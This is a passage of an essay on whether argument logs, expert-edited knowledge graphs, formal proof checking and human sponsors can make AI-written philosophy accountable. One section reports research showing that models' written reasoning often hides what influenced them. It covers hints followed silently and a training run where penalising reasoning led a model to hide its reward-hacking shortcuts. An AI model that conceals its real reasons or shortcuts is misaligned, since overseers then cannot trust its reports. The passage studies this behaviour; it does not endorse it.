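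Each argument in the record includes its premises and an explicit claim about how they jointly support the conclusion. Users can give grounds for that claim or object to it, as they can with any other claim. In the liar log, someone could grant lines 1 and 2 and object only to line 4.

This doesn't have to lead to an endless regress if claims of support in the log need a defense only when somebody gives a reason to doubt them. Such a regress occurs in Lewis Carroll's "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles" (1895), where the Tortoise accepts two premises but won't accept the conclusion until Achilles writes down, as a further premise, that the conclusion follows from them. The Tortoise then demands another premise saying that the conclusion follows from those three, and so on, but never gives a reason to doubt that it follows.

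Pensatura also separates what an author argued from later improvements, and keeps rival readings of a text. A reader who found a weak premise could then see whether it came from Priest or from a model's restatement of him.

Clay and Ontiveros say that their working prototype does these things, uses the proof checker Lean on arguments that someone has put into formal language, and includes some tools for estimating probabilities. So far it covers only philosophical questions about AI research. One of Clay's examples is how much authority a laboratory should give an AI system that helped design the tests used to assess it. The aims are to extend the prototype to policymaking and medicine and to make it good enough to challenge the best philosophers on a question. Clay is asking philosophers to help decide what would count as success, so nobody can yet say how close the prototype is.

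The record's size could be a problem for critics, because people could object to any line but would read very few of them. Clay puts current usage at about 2 billion tokens (words or parts of words) a day and expects hundreds of billions by the end of March 2027. Much of that must be text that models read or discard. Even if only one token in 10,000 ended up in the record, it would grow by 200,000 tokens a day at current usage, which is more than a long book.

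Justin Weinberg, who published the post on Daily Nous, is ambivalent for other reasons. He doubts that philosophy is mainly about producing answers, dislikes the drive for "philosophical efficiency", and worries about what such technology might replace. He still thinks the technology would be an important achievement if it came close to working. His first doubt applies to logs in general. Priest has persuaded few colleagues that there are true contradictions, but many more now regard the view as coherent and worth arguing with. A log organised around conclusions could easily leave out that kind of progress.

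### Open cognitive graphs

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), writing about teaching in *How should AI knowledge be governed?*, propose a record that gives named people a larger role. A pupil who disagrees with a teacher's marking can ask for reasons or consult another teacher, but if a chatbot keeps misleading students about a concept, teachers cannot go in and correct the chatbot.

Their open cognitive graph is a subject map that experts can edit. It shows which concepts students need before others, which ideas in different fields are analogous, which intermediate ideas help, and which misunderstandings are common. Every concept and link lists who contributed it, what evidence supports it and when it was last validated. AI can suggest additions, but experts accept, reject or change them, and their disagreements stay visible in the graph.

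In a logic course, the graph might show that students should learn why a contradiction entails everything in standard logic before they study paraconsistent logic. It might also list "dialetheists think every contradiction is true" as a common misunderstanding. Li and colleagues also distinguish a trunk of agreed knowledge from branches where views differ. The derivation of a contradiction from the liar sentence could go in the trunk, with dialetheism and its rivals on separate branches.

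Editors have to decide what belongs in the trunk, though, and in philosophy that gives them a lot of power. They might have filed dialetheism under misunderstandings if they had drawn up the graph when most philosophers thought it too outrageous to discuss. Later readers could at least have seen from the names and dates whom to argue with. A correction to the graph also helps students only if the chatbot they use follows it.

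### A proof that needs no author

The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859, is about where a certain function equals zero. Those points govern how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean.

Lean is a language for writing proofs and a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took people about 20 work-years. In 2026 an AI system produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines long, in 11 days.

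A day after Alpöge's release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code and got the same result. Two independent tools confirmed that it proved the Riemann hypothesis as stated in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where experts had already vetted the wording. As KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) points out, Alpöge therefore couldn't have worded the hypothesis to suit his proof. Several separately written checkers also accepted every step. Two of those checkers have themselves been formally proved unable to accept a false proof, provided standard set theory is sound.

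The premises are on record too. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, found that the main theorems depend on only three axioms, all standard in Lean. Under one of them, two statements count as equal if each implies the other. Anyone who doubts the result would have to reject one of these axioms, or find a fault in the wording or one that all the checkers share.

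In this case, the record fully replaces an author who answers for the proof. The hypothesis would still be proved if Alpöge, Claude and Anthropic all refused to answer questions, and nobody has to trust any of them or understand the proof. KIberblick noted on 22 November that nobody yet understood it.

### What a checker leaves open

Lean can't check whether a formal statement means what people think it means. Kevin Buzzard gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is 3 or more. Buzzard writes a version that looks right and that Lean accepts as a statement, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

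Nobody could prove that version, but people can prove a statement weaker than the advertised one. Of the 290 results in OpenAI's October release that came with Lean code, Buzzard reports that in about 38 the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle a problem open since 1960, but its code proves a corollary. OpenAI never said that the code covered the main theorem in these cases, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" could easily assume it did.

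Philosophical disputes are often mostly about wording. Lean could easily confirm that lines 1 and 2 of the liar log entail line 3. Philosophers mostly accept this entailment already, but they disagree about whether the premises are true and what "true" and "not" mean in them.

Someone can respond to a valid argument by accepting its conclusion or by doubting its premises. Their doubt about the conclusion can't exceed the sum of their doubts about the premises. A reader who gives line 1 a 90% chance and line 2 an 80% chance has 30 points of doubt in total, so they should give the conclusion at least a 70% chance. But a reader who starts out 95% sure that there are no true contradictions must divide at least 95 points of doubt between the premises. Both readers accept line 4. Most philosophers with a view on the matter reason like the second reader, and their theories of truth differ mainly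 in which premises they doubt.

Lean isn't neutral on this subject either. Its rules include the standard principle that a contradiction entails everything. Given the revised line 1 as an assumption, Lean would accept a proof that M is both true and not true, followed by a proof that Brisbane is not in Australia. Priest rejects that last step. Hales explains that Lean's underlying theory descends from one response to Russell's paradox about the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. The theory avoids the contradiction by treating any attempt to write down such a set as a grammatical error, whereas Priest would accept the contradiction.

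Logicians can get around this by describing Priest's logic inside Lean as a mathematical object. Lean can then check that, under his rules, a contradiction doesn't entail everything. It can't check whether people ought to reason by those rules, or whether consistent theories of truth are more contrived than Priest's, as he claims. In a log, his claim would be a premise with a list of sources, and readers would have to compare the theories themselves.

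### Whether the log gives the model's real reasons

A log shows an argument that the model wrote, but something else may have led the model to its conclusion. Researchers have found that the reasoning a model writes before its answer is often not faithful, meaning that it doesn't reflect the processing that produced the answer.

Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, gave 12 models multiple-choice questions with misleading hints attached, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer. In 10,506 cases a model followed the hint to a wrong answer. Young searched these cases for words related to the hint and found them in both the reasoning and the answer in 32%, in the reasoning alone in 55%, and in neither in 12%. A log of only the final answers would therefore have missed the hint's influence in most cases. One model left the hint out of its answer after mentioning it in its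 reasoning 95% of the time, and another did so 20% of the time. A word search is crude, since a model can write "pattern" without meaning the hint, but that is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

The reasoning can also stay much the same when the conclusion changes. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, gave eight models documents that contradicted what they had learned in training. In 71 cases, a model gave opposite answers to the same question under two sets of instructions. The reasoning behind these opposite answers was almost as similar as the reasoning behind matching answers (0.78 against 0.82, compared with 0.14 for unrelated questions). For example, one model twice recalled that Tsutomu Seki was a Japanese astronomer who had discovered a comet and taught guitar, but it accepted a document calling him a politician the first time and rejected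 it the second.

The sample is small, and GPT-4o's reasoning did change with its answers. Similarity scores can also miss a single "not" that an argument may depend on. Even so, the result is a reason to doubt that a log shows why a model took a side. A model could, for example, write nearly the same survey of the liar paradox whichever conclusion it gave.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that a model's written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to reach the answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) likewise links the reasoning's influence to the difficulty of the task. A model may hardly need to work anything out to present the standard case for dialetheism, which is familiar, so its written reasoning could play little part in what it concludes. A new objection to Priest's logic would probably require the model to work out more in writing.

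Training can make a model's written reasoning a worse record of what it did. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally extended a penalty for shortcuts (getting a good score without properly doing the task) to the model's written reasoning. The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Over the run, words to do with shortcuts became 61% rarer in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the total number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled.

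This run was small and was not part of any released model. But mentions of shortcuts stayed about level in a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the grader, so the penalty probably caused the fall. Google gives this as a reason for not penalising what its models write in their reasoning.

The same could happen to argument logs. If a developer rewarded a model for logs that looked careful, the model might learn to list respectable premises and leave out whatever had actually influenced it. It would be safer to grade the log as a public argument and not grade the private reasoning, so that the private reasoning remains of some use as evidence.

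### Whether hidden reasons matter

An author's motives may not matter if readers are judging only the public argument. If Priest had become a dialetheist for personal reasons, the step from lines 1 and 2 to line 3 would be just as good. Nobody asked what had moved Claude before accepting the Riemann proof. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) also found no consistent link between unfaithful reasoning and wrong answers, so a reader who discovers that a model's stated reasons weren't its real ones can't conclude that its answer is wrong.

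The case for relying on an open record is convincing for anything readers can check on the page, but less convincing for what the log leaves out. Suppose a model defends dialetheism because Ana said she believed it. The log will list arguments, probably decent ones, but it won't list Ana's belief as a premise, and it may omit the rival theory that raises the strongest objections to them. Readers who knew about Ana would look for omissions, but they won't if they think the log records an open-minded search.

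Hidden reasons also limit what criticism can achieve. If an author holds a view because of line 2 and a critic refutes line 2, the author has a reason to change her mind. But if line 2 played no part in producing a model's view, the model can replace the refuted premise in seconds, and do so repeatedly. People do this too, but each new premise takes them some effort and usually causes them some embarrassment.

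Readers can partly test for this without knowing what happens inside the model, by making the same request with Ana's opinion, with Ben's and with neither, and comparing the three logs. If the list of rival theories changes with the user's opinion, the log is a poor guide to the debate, even if each line is sound. Publishing this comparison alongside a log would be useful and take almost no effort.

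### Who reads it

Dozens of people compiled the Riemann proof within a day, some with very large computers, because the result was famous and they had agreed beforehand on what to check. Few philosophical arguments will attract that kind of attention, especially when models produce them faster than anyone can answer. If an argument log has no objections, the argument may be sound, or nobody may have opened the log. To tell the difference, readers need to know who has examined which lines and when, as they would with one of Li and colleagues' graphs.

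Somebody also has to deal with the objections that do arrive. A model can draft a reply to every one, but it shouldn't also decide whether its own replies are good enough. In the liar log, the important event was the decision on 12 March that the objection to line 2 had succeeded and the line had to change. If the model makes that decision, critics will again wonder whether it concedes to everyone. A person who makes it needs to understand the objection and be willing to explain the decision.

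The student with a chatbot could keep a log of the conversation, but without other readers it would do little more than organise the page. A journal already has referees who could read such a log and ask the person who submitted the paper to reply line by line. The unattended agent could link its posts about dialetheism to a public log, where a logician who spotted a misdescribed theory could correct it once, beside the relevant line, instead of searching a dozen discussion sites. But the agent's user has stopped paying attention, and unless somebody else has agreed to read objections, the logician's may go unanswered while the agent keeps posting.

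## Can a human sponsor supply the missing accountability?

The logician would be more likely to get a reply if someone had agreed beforehand to deal with objections. A human sponsor is a named person who vouches for an AI-written argument and accepts the consequences if the argument is bad. Several philosophers have proposed this role, or a similar one, for academic journals. In the summer of 2026, one leading journal published a paper on roughly those terms and then decided not to do so again.

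### The sponsorship model

In *Publishing Robots*, Eva and colleagues argue that journals should accept excellent papers by AI if at least one person sponsors each paper, just as they would accept an excellent paper that someone wrote in his sleep. They imagine two logicians, Laura and Bill, who think their colleagues have neglected a problem. Laura and Bill prompt a model to survey a large literature and categorise it in an original way. They then read the manuscript, check the citations and do whatever else they would do before submitting a paper of their own. If they think the result is excellent, they submit it to a journal, disclose that an AI wrote it, and vouch for it. Editors and referees treat it like any other paper. The byline could be "Bard via Laura and Bill" (Bard was a Google chatbot), though Eva and colleagues are open to other conventions.

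They also want a limit on numbers, so that AI submissions don't swamp journals, and suggest four possible rules:

- A journal reviews only a certain number of AI submissions a year.
- A philosopher may sponsor only one AI submission a year.
- Every AI submission needs at least three sponsors.
- Anyone who sponsors an AI paper at a journal may not submit their own work there for a year.

If a sponsored paper contains plagiarism or invented sources, Eva and colleagues would mainly blame the sponsor, who chose to submit it, but also the editors, who chose to publish it. Nobody can reasonably expect referees and editors to know every source that a model might misreport, so it makes sense for the sponsor to do much of the checking. A sponsor who checks as carefully as a referee is in effect an extra referee whom the journal doesn't have to find.

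To show that people hold editors accountable, Eva and colleagues cite the feminist philosophy journal *Hypatia*, whose editorial team apologised after publishing an article on transracialism in 2017. The complaint they describe was that the article demeaned transgender people and Black people, which is a different charge from getting its sources wrong. This precedent may worry heterodox authors, because editors who expect to share the blame for a paper's thesis have a reason to avoid unpopular theses, whoever wrote them.

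Eva and colleagues argue that even if sponsorship doesn't provide enough accountability, publication doesn't require it, since journals publish papers by authors who have died or who use pseudonyms. The *Journal of Controversial Ideas* told them that it considers submissions even when its editors don't know who the author is. Nobody could then impose consequences on the author under their real name.

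Such papers are rare, though, and each takes someone time to write. A journal can tolerate a few authors who will never answer for their work if nearly all the others will. The fallback is less convincing for papers that anyone can produce in minutes, and Eva and colleagues seem to recognise this when they recommend a limit.

### Guarantors and authors

Schuklenk's simpler proposal is that editors should stop trying to find out who or what wrote a manuscript, and should instead judge the work and require a guarantor for every submission. A guarantor is an identifiable person who warrants that the paper's claims are accurate and its sources genuine, and who accepts professional consequences if they aren't. The guarantor answers for submitting the paper but needn't have written any of it. Drummond Rennie of the medical journal *JAMA* and his colleagues argued for guarantors long before language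 models existed.

Laura and Bill tell the journal that a model wrote their paper, but Schuklenk's guarantor wouldn't have to. His scheme therefore couldn't cap AI submissions, because editors wouldn't know which ones to count. Yet he mentions authors who submit two or three full-length manuscripts a week, all of which would have a guarantor under his proposal.

He argues in part that detection tools are unreliable and misclassify the prose of non-native English speakers. Desai and colleagues' results suggest that detection is now much better than he assumes. But his view that editors should judge the work and leave questions of credit to hiring committees doesn't depend on how reliable detection is.

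It is also unclear what a guarantor could warrant in philosophy. Nobody can guarantee that some contradictions are true, as dialetheism claims. A guarantor of a paper on dialetheism could promise only that the articles it cites exist, that Priest holds the views it attributes to him and that its proofs are valid. That promise would still be useful, because these are the points on which readers most need to trust somebody.

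Most journals have chosen a stricter rule. Purdy, in *Journal and Publisher AI Policy Statements*, found that every policy he analysed bars AI from being listed as an author. The policies define authors as people who have integrity, can take responsibility for accuracy and can answer for their decisions. According to Daily Nous' *Ethics Announces AI Policy*, *Ethics*, a leading journal of moral and political philosophy, requires authors to take "full moral and legal responsibility" for their assertions, arguments and sources. Since AI can't do so, the journal won't consider papers that an AI has authored or co-authored. Authors may include some AI-generated content if they disclose it. The editors may ban people who break the rules from submitting or reviewing.

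Douglas Portmore, the editor-in-chief, had set out the reasoning in an earlier editorial. In the passage that Daily Nous' *Editor of Ethics Floats AI-Use Guidelines* reproduces, he argues that authors must take responsibility for what the paper asserts, not just for using an AI tool. An author who admits trusting a chatbot too much has therefore not yet answered for a false claim about Priest.

Other journals go further. The Kennedy Institute of Ethics Journal's *AI policy added to KIEJ submission guidelines* requires authors to confirm that they haven't used generative AI for their manuscript's content, style or citations, and the journal may retract articles that violate this condition. The *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* (BJPS 2026) has a policy that its editors call precautionary and expect to change. They would rather be too restrictive than too permissive, and they see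 philosophy as a discipline conducted "by persons, for persons" that aims at understanding as well as truths.

Because AI can't take responsibility for a paper, journals have good reason to require a person who can. A sponsor could meet that requirement by taking responsibility for a paper without having written it. To exclude sponsored papers, a journal needs a further reason, such as the BJPS editors' view of what philosophy is for, or the preference at *Ethics* for ideas that originate with the author. Those reasons may be good, but they would apply even if every AI-written paper had a fully accountable sponsor.

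### What a name guarantees in practice

All these rules assume that putting a person's name on a paper makes its contents more trustworthy. A dispute in bioethics suggests how far that is true. In August 2025 the *Journal of Medical Ethics* published an article by Alexis Demas about the Enhanced Games, a sports event that allows performance-enhancing drugs. According to the Prindle Institute, Ognjen Arandjelović criticized both the article's argument and its references in another journal, *Bioethics*. The critique, whose title includes the phrase "citation fiction", proposes that editors do more to check that references are sound. Daily Nous reports that it prompted Schuklenk's editorial about AI submissions.

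The article had a named author, and the journal had editors and referees, but the public challenge to the article's references came from an outsider about seven months after publication. A name gives critics someone to address and lets readers connect the episode with the author's other work, but it doesn't show that anybody checked the references before publication. Checking that a source exists takes a few minutes, so a journal that wants references checked could ask the sponsor for a link and the relevant passage for each citation.

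A name also deters carelessness only if somebody is willing to impose consequences. Munger (2026), in *Editors Should Reject Bad AI-Written Academic Articles Because They're Bad*, describes three papers that reputable journals asked him to review within two months. He judged all three to be largely or substantially AI-generated, though the required disclosures were missing or incomplete. He told the editors, but none would act on the disclosures, and some said they couldn't. He could only mention his concerns in a critical review. Munger relied on his own sense of how AI writes, so he may have been wrong about some of them. Still, an author who hears such stories has little reason to fear punishment for breaking a disclosure rule.

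### The experiment at *Philosophy & Public Affairs*

In July 2026 *Philosophy & Public Affairs* published an article that Claude had mostly written, and the editors knew this when they accepted it. Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, explained in *Philosophy Journal Publishes Largely AI-Authored Article* on 13 August how he had produced it. He supplied the thesis and compared his role to that of a "heavy-handed supervisor" who co-writes with a doctoral student, as happens in some disciplines. He focused the topic, developed some of the arguments, edited some of the prose, corrected errors and approved the drafts, and Claude did the rest.

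The byline named only Goldstein. He mentioned Claude in the acknowledgements, which the journal prints at the end of an article. According to Svensson (2026), in *Borde filosofer använda mer AI?* ("Should philosophers use more AI?"), he also included a report on how he had worked with the model. Jason Brennan, the editor-in-chief, told Svensson by email that Claude wasn't a co-author because the publisher, Wiley, doesn't allow AI systems to be authors. A rule intended to protect accountability had therefore made the byline less informative. The byline showed who would answer for the article, but readers had to reach the end to learn that Claude had written most of it.

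Other writers have tried to make the byline more honest. Earp (2026), in *Human slop, AI criticism, and schmauthorship*, published a post that Claude had written with minimal prompting and editing. He put his name on it but explained at the top that the name stood for "something like editorship", or perhaps "schmauthorship". Singer (2026), in *why reject the best?*, would have contributors choose between four roles: author, co-author with people or AI, prompter, or "corresponding agent", who only submits the article and deals with the editors about revisions. The journal would publish the role alongside a detector's estimate of how much of the text AI had generated. Singer co-edits the *Journal of Controversial Ideas* but is proposing this in a personal capacity. Under his scheme, Goldstein would probably count as a co-author with AI, and Laura and Bill as prompters.

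Goldstein said that his goal was to discover new and important truths, and that using AI well leads to more of them. He offered eight tips for philosophers who wanted to try it. His post had attracted more than 340 comments by late September, and Svensson reports that the discussion quickly turned to the purpose of philosophy. Some commenters agreed that it was to find truths and that philosophers should accept help in finding them, but others thought Goldstein was giving up what made the work worth doing. Critics also complained that the article was wordy, complicated and clumsily written. Another common complaint about AI philosophy is that models only repeat old ideas in new words. Svensson replies that human philosophers have long written clumsily too, and that few of them can claim an entirely new idea.

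Some of the concern was about disclosure. In *Philosophically speaking*, Linacre (2026) quotes Brennan's answer that it was reasonable to ask whether journals should require more prominent disclosure, and that the comments might influence the journal's eventual policy.

By 24 August the journal had decided to prohibit AI-authored content. Daily Nous' *After Experiment, Journal Decides to Prohibit AI-Authored Content* quotes the new policy, which associate editor Seth Lazar shared. According to the policy, journals have at least two functions, spreading new knowledge and identifying talented researchers. There are many other ways to share knowledge but few other ways to identify talented researchers, and talent here means roughly what people can do on their own or with other researchers.

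Eva and colleagues had rejected this kind of reason in advance, because they leave hiring committees to work out who deserves a job. But the journal's editors have a point about the alternatives, since a good AI-written paper can reach readers on a website, while a graduate student can't easily replace a publication in a leading journal as evidence of ability. A separate venue for AI-assisted work might satisfy both sides. The Marc Sanders Foundation is trying something similar. *Sanders Foundation Adds New Prize for 2027* (Weinberg, 2026) reports that the foundation will keep its usual prize in philosophy of mind and add a one-time prize for essays that may include AI assistance. Entrants must remove anything that would reveal who they are or whether a model helped them.

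The journal's stated reason for the ban concerns credit, not any failure by Goldstein to answer for the article. He had disclosed Claude's role, described his method and defended the experiment under his own name, and he presumably understood a thesis he had supplied himself. If the article contains a serious mistake, philosophers know whose other work to read more sceptically. But he did much more than a sponsor would have to do, so his case is weak evidence of how well someone who had only approved a finished paper could answer for it.

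The ban may also discourage other authors from being as open as Goldstein was, since they can no longer publish a paper in *Philosophy & Public Affairs* if they disclose that a model wrote most of it, but may still succeed if they conceal this. Daily Nous' *How Much AI-Generated Text Is In Today's Philosophy Journals?* (2026) gives Maximilian Noichl's estimate that 12% of the philosophy published in 2026 involves some AI assistance.

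### Approving what someone else wrote

Schwitzgebel doubts that experts who approve a model's text have thought as hard as if they had written it. In the passage Daily Nous quotes, he adds that even experts don't know everything that influences their choice of words. They would have phrased a sentence slightly differently from the model, perhaps without knowing why, and readers would have taken something different from it. Suppose a model writes that consistent theories of truth "merely postpone" the liar paradox. A sponsor may read past the phrase because it sounds familiar. If she were writing the sentence herself, she might stop to ask whether every such theory does that. Schwitzgebel doesn't reject all use of language models in philosophical writing.

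One reply is that people already answer for work that others do for them. *What May Artificial Intelligence Do for Writers?* (Weinberg, 2026) discusses Kyle van Oosterum's principle that writers may ask a model to do whatever they may ask a person to do, other things being equal. An author can't blame a published error on a human assistant or a model. But van Oosterum's examples are limited tasks, such as transcribing interviews, suggesting cuts and raising objections to a thesis. His principle rules out having a model write the whole article without acknowledgement, and it doesn't show that a writer who acknowledges the model's work has understood the article.

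Earp and his co-authors offer a closer comparison, with the senior scientists who guide a large team's project and determine its scope, and who count as authors even though others do much of the work. Inframethodology's *Why Scholars and Students Should Write Their Own Sentences and Paragraphs* gives a reason to be wary of such comparisons. In many research scandals, authors have blamed errors and even fabrications on their assistants and co-authors. A sponsor could likewise blame the model, unless the journal makes clear that signing for a paper rules out that excuse.

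A sponsor reviewing a paper for approval can also catch some failings more easily than others. She can check each citation and each step of a proof. She is less likely to notice that the paper leaves out the strongest rival theory, because nothing on the page points to it. To notice, she needs to know the subject well enough to list the rival theories herself.

Requiring three sponsors might help if they all check carefully. Suppose a careful sponsor has a 50% chance of spotting a particular error. Three working independently would catch it 87.5% of the time. But if each relies on the other two and reads so quickly that the chance falls to 20%, together they would catch it only 49% of the time, slightly less often than one careful sponsor. When the error is found, each can also say that someone else was supposed to check that part. A journal could reduce this problem by recording which sponsor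 checked which part.

### Vouching without believing

A sponsor might vouch for a paper whose conclusion she thinks is false. Eva and colleagues don't see this as a problem. They imagine that Gettier didn't care whether his paper's conclusions were true and wrote it only to get tenure. That might have been dishonest, but philosophy would still have been worse off without the paper. Editors also don't ask authors about their motives.

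The reply is even stronger for sponsors, because they can say what they are vouching for. A logician who rejects true contradictions could sponsor a model's defence of dialetheism with a note saying that she has checked the sources and proofs and thinks the argument deserves an answer, but doesn't accept its conclusion. She may even check it better than a convinced dialetheist, who would be less inclined to question each step. Readers would be misled only if they took her signature as an endorsement of the thesis.

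None of the four limits directly addresses this objection. But someone who may sponsor only one paper a year will probably choose one she thinks is important, whether or not she agrees with it. Her choice gives readers some of the information they normally get from a human author's decision to publish. They can't get it from the fact that a chatbot argued for a view, because a chatbot will argue for anything.

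### One sponsor with hundreds of papers

Signing a paper takes seconds, so one person could sponsor as many papers as a model can write. The signature would then be almost worthless, since nobody could have checked them all. A sponsor of 100 papers also has no more reputation to lose than if she had sponsored one. Once critics have exposed the first few bad papers, she has little left to lose on the rest.

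This is the objection that the limits are best suited to meet, although people could get round each of them.

| Limit | What it helps with | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| A journal caps its AI submissions | Keeps referees' workload manageable | Sponsors who check least can submit first and fill the quota |
| One AI submission per sponsor a year | Stops mass sponsorship and leaves time to study the paper | Journals don't know what someone has sponsored elsewhere |
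| At least three sponsors | Makes careless approval less likely and adds people who can answer questions | Three friends can sign for one another without reading much |
| No work of one's own at that journal for a year | Makes sponsors give up something they value | People with no work of their own give up nothing, and others can use a different journal each time |

The second limit has the most effect because it makes a sponsor's signature scarce. Someone who now submits two manuscripts a week would have to pick one from the year's output. But the limit would work only if journals shared a register of sponsors and people disclosed that their papers were AI-written, since an author who hides a model's role can ignore all four limits.

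Journals have so far made their own rules. *Coordinating the Philosophy Profession's Response to the Use of AI in Research* (Weinberg 2026) considers a joint response, and journal editors plan to hold a conference in April 2027. A shared register would be a practical topic for it, since no journal can set one up alone. The editors could also agree on what a sponsor has to check, so that a signature means the same thing at different journals.

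### Questions the sponsor can't answer

Pennock (2026) argues in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* that these scientists must oversee the AI carefully, disclose what it contributed, and answer questions and concerns from other scientists and the public. A conscientious sponsor can do the first two, but she may be unable to answer a referee's questions about reasoning she didn't do.

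A sponsor can pass a referee's question to a model, which may well give a better answer than she could. That may be enough if the referee only wants to know whether the argument has a good defence. But the model's defence might contradict another part of the paper, and a sponsor who doesn't understand the argument won't notice. Someone still has to decide which answer the paper now depends on.

Eva and colleagues could point out that dead authors can't answer questions either, and that other philosophers sometimes defend their arguments for them. But those are arguments that people already find interesting, and a new AI-written paper may have nobody except its sponsor to defend it.

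In some cases no human could fully explain the argument. When *Ethics* published its policy, Martin Peterson raised the possibility of a moral argument so complex that nobody could follow every detail, and an AI had to check its validity. A sponsor of such a paper could explain its premises and how the AI had checked the argument. She could sensibly rely on a formal proof checker for the rest. But if the difficult step depended on judging which theory was simpler, she would be asking readers to trust the model.

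Universities face a similar problem with students. Weinberg (2026), in *Pitt HPS's AI Policy*, reproduces a draft policy for graduate students in history and philosophy of science at the University of Pittsburgh. The policy requires students to meet four separate requirements, for AI responsibility, transparency, intelligibility and writing. A student who accepts responsibility for a text and discloses how they produced it must therefore still meet the intelligibility and writing requirements.

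Journals could find out whether a sponsor understands a paper by talking to her. Before accepting it, an editor could ask her the referees' questions in a half-hour call, and she would answer without a model's help. Journals would need to do this only for AI-written papers they were about to publish. These calls would put nervous speakers and people less fluent in English at a disadvantage, so the editor should let sponsors answer slowly and consult the paper.

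Lazar, who shared the *Philosophy & Public Affairs* ban, also sees a larger role for talking in person. Weinberg (2026), in *New*, quotes his plans for *Oxford Studies in Philosophy of AI and Computing*, a series with an annual conference as well as a volume. Lazar thinks the conference is especially important now that AI can produce a superficially plausible philosophy paper in one attempt. A speaker who has only approved such a paper would probably struggle to answer an unexpected question from the audience.

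A sponsor does provide a kind of continuity that models lack. Like Priest, she can say in print what would change her mind, or at least what would make her withdraw the paper. If a critic meets that condition three years later, the developer may have retired the model that wrote the paper, but the sponsor's commitment will still stand. Readers can see whether she keeps it and judge her next paper accordingly. She is more likely to keep track of such commitments if she has made only a few.

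### Where nobody submits anything

Journals can insist on a sponsor because they can refuse to publish. Discussion sites could likewise accept an autonomous agent's posts only if a named user takes responsibility for them. The user who deployed an agent to stir up interest in logic would then risk losing his own account when it misdescribed a theory of truth, which might persuade him to read its posts. Until he read them, critics could blame him, but nobody could explain to them what the agent had written.

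When a student asks a chatbot for the best argument for dialetheism, the response goes straight to the student, without passing anyone who could refuse to publish it. The developer can answer for how the model generally handles such requests, but it hasn't read this response. If the student hands it in or posts it under their own name, they become something like its sponsor for other people, but no one is accountable to the student for it.

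Teachers are best able to correct what a chatbot tells their students, which might make them natural sponsors. But some philosophers want to limit AI's role in teaching. Eva and colleagues are happy for journals to publish AI's work but don't want AI to teach philosophy classes, because they see a unique value in dialogue between a human teacher and a student. Some departments go further. Weinberg (2026), in *Philosophy Department Bans AI Use*, reports that philosophers at Trinity College in Connecticut voted unanimously to forbid AI in their courses "in any capacity and for any purpose", including summarising readings and coming up with ideas. The ban may help students learn to think for themselves, but a student who uses a chatbot anyway will be reluctant to show the teacher what it wrote.

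Where a department does allow chatbots, a teacher can vouch for a particular page by reading it and putting it on the course website. Vouching for private conversations is much harder. If 200 students each ask ten questions a week for twelve weeks, the chatbot will produce 24,000 answers, which would take 800 hours to read at two minutes each.

The teacher could instead check a random sample of 100 of the chatbot's answers, with the students' permission, and publish the results. This wouldn't make anyone accountable for the answer a student is reading. But students would know roughly how often the chatbot misdescribes a rival theory, and whom to tell when they find another mistake.
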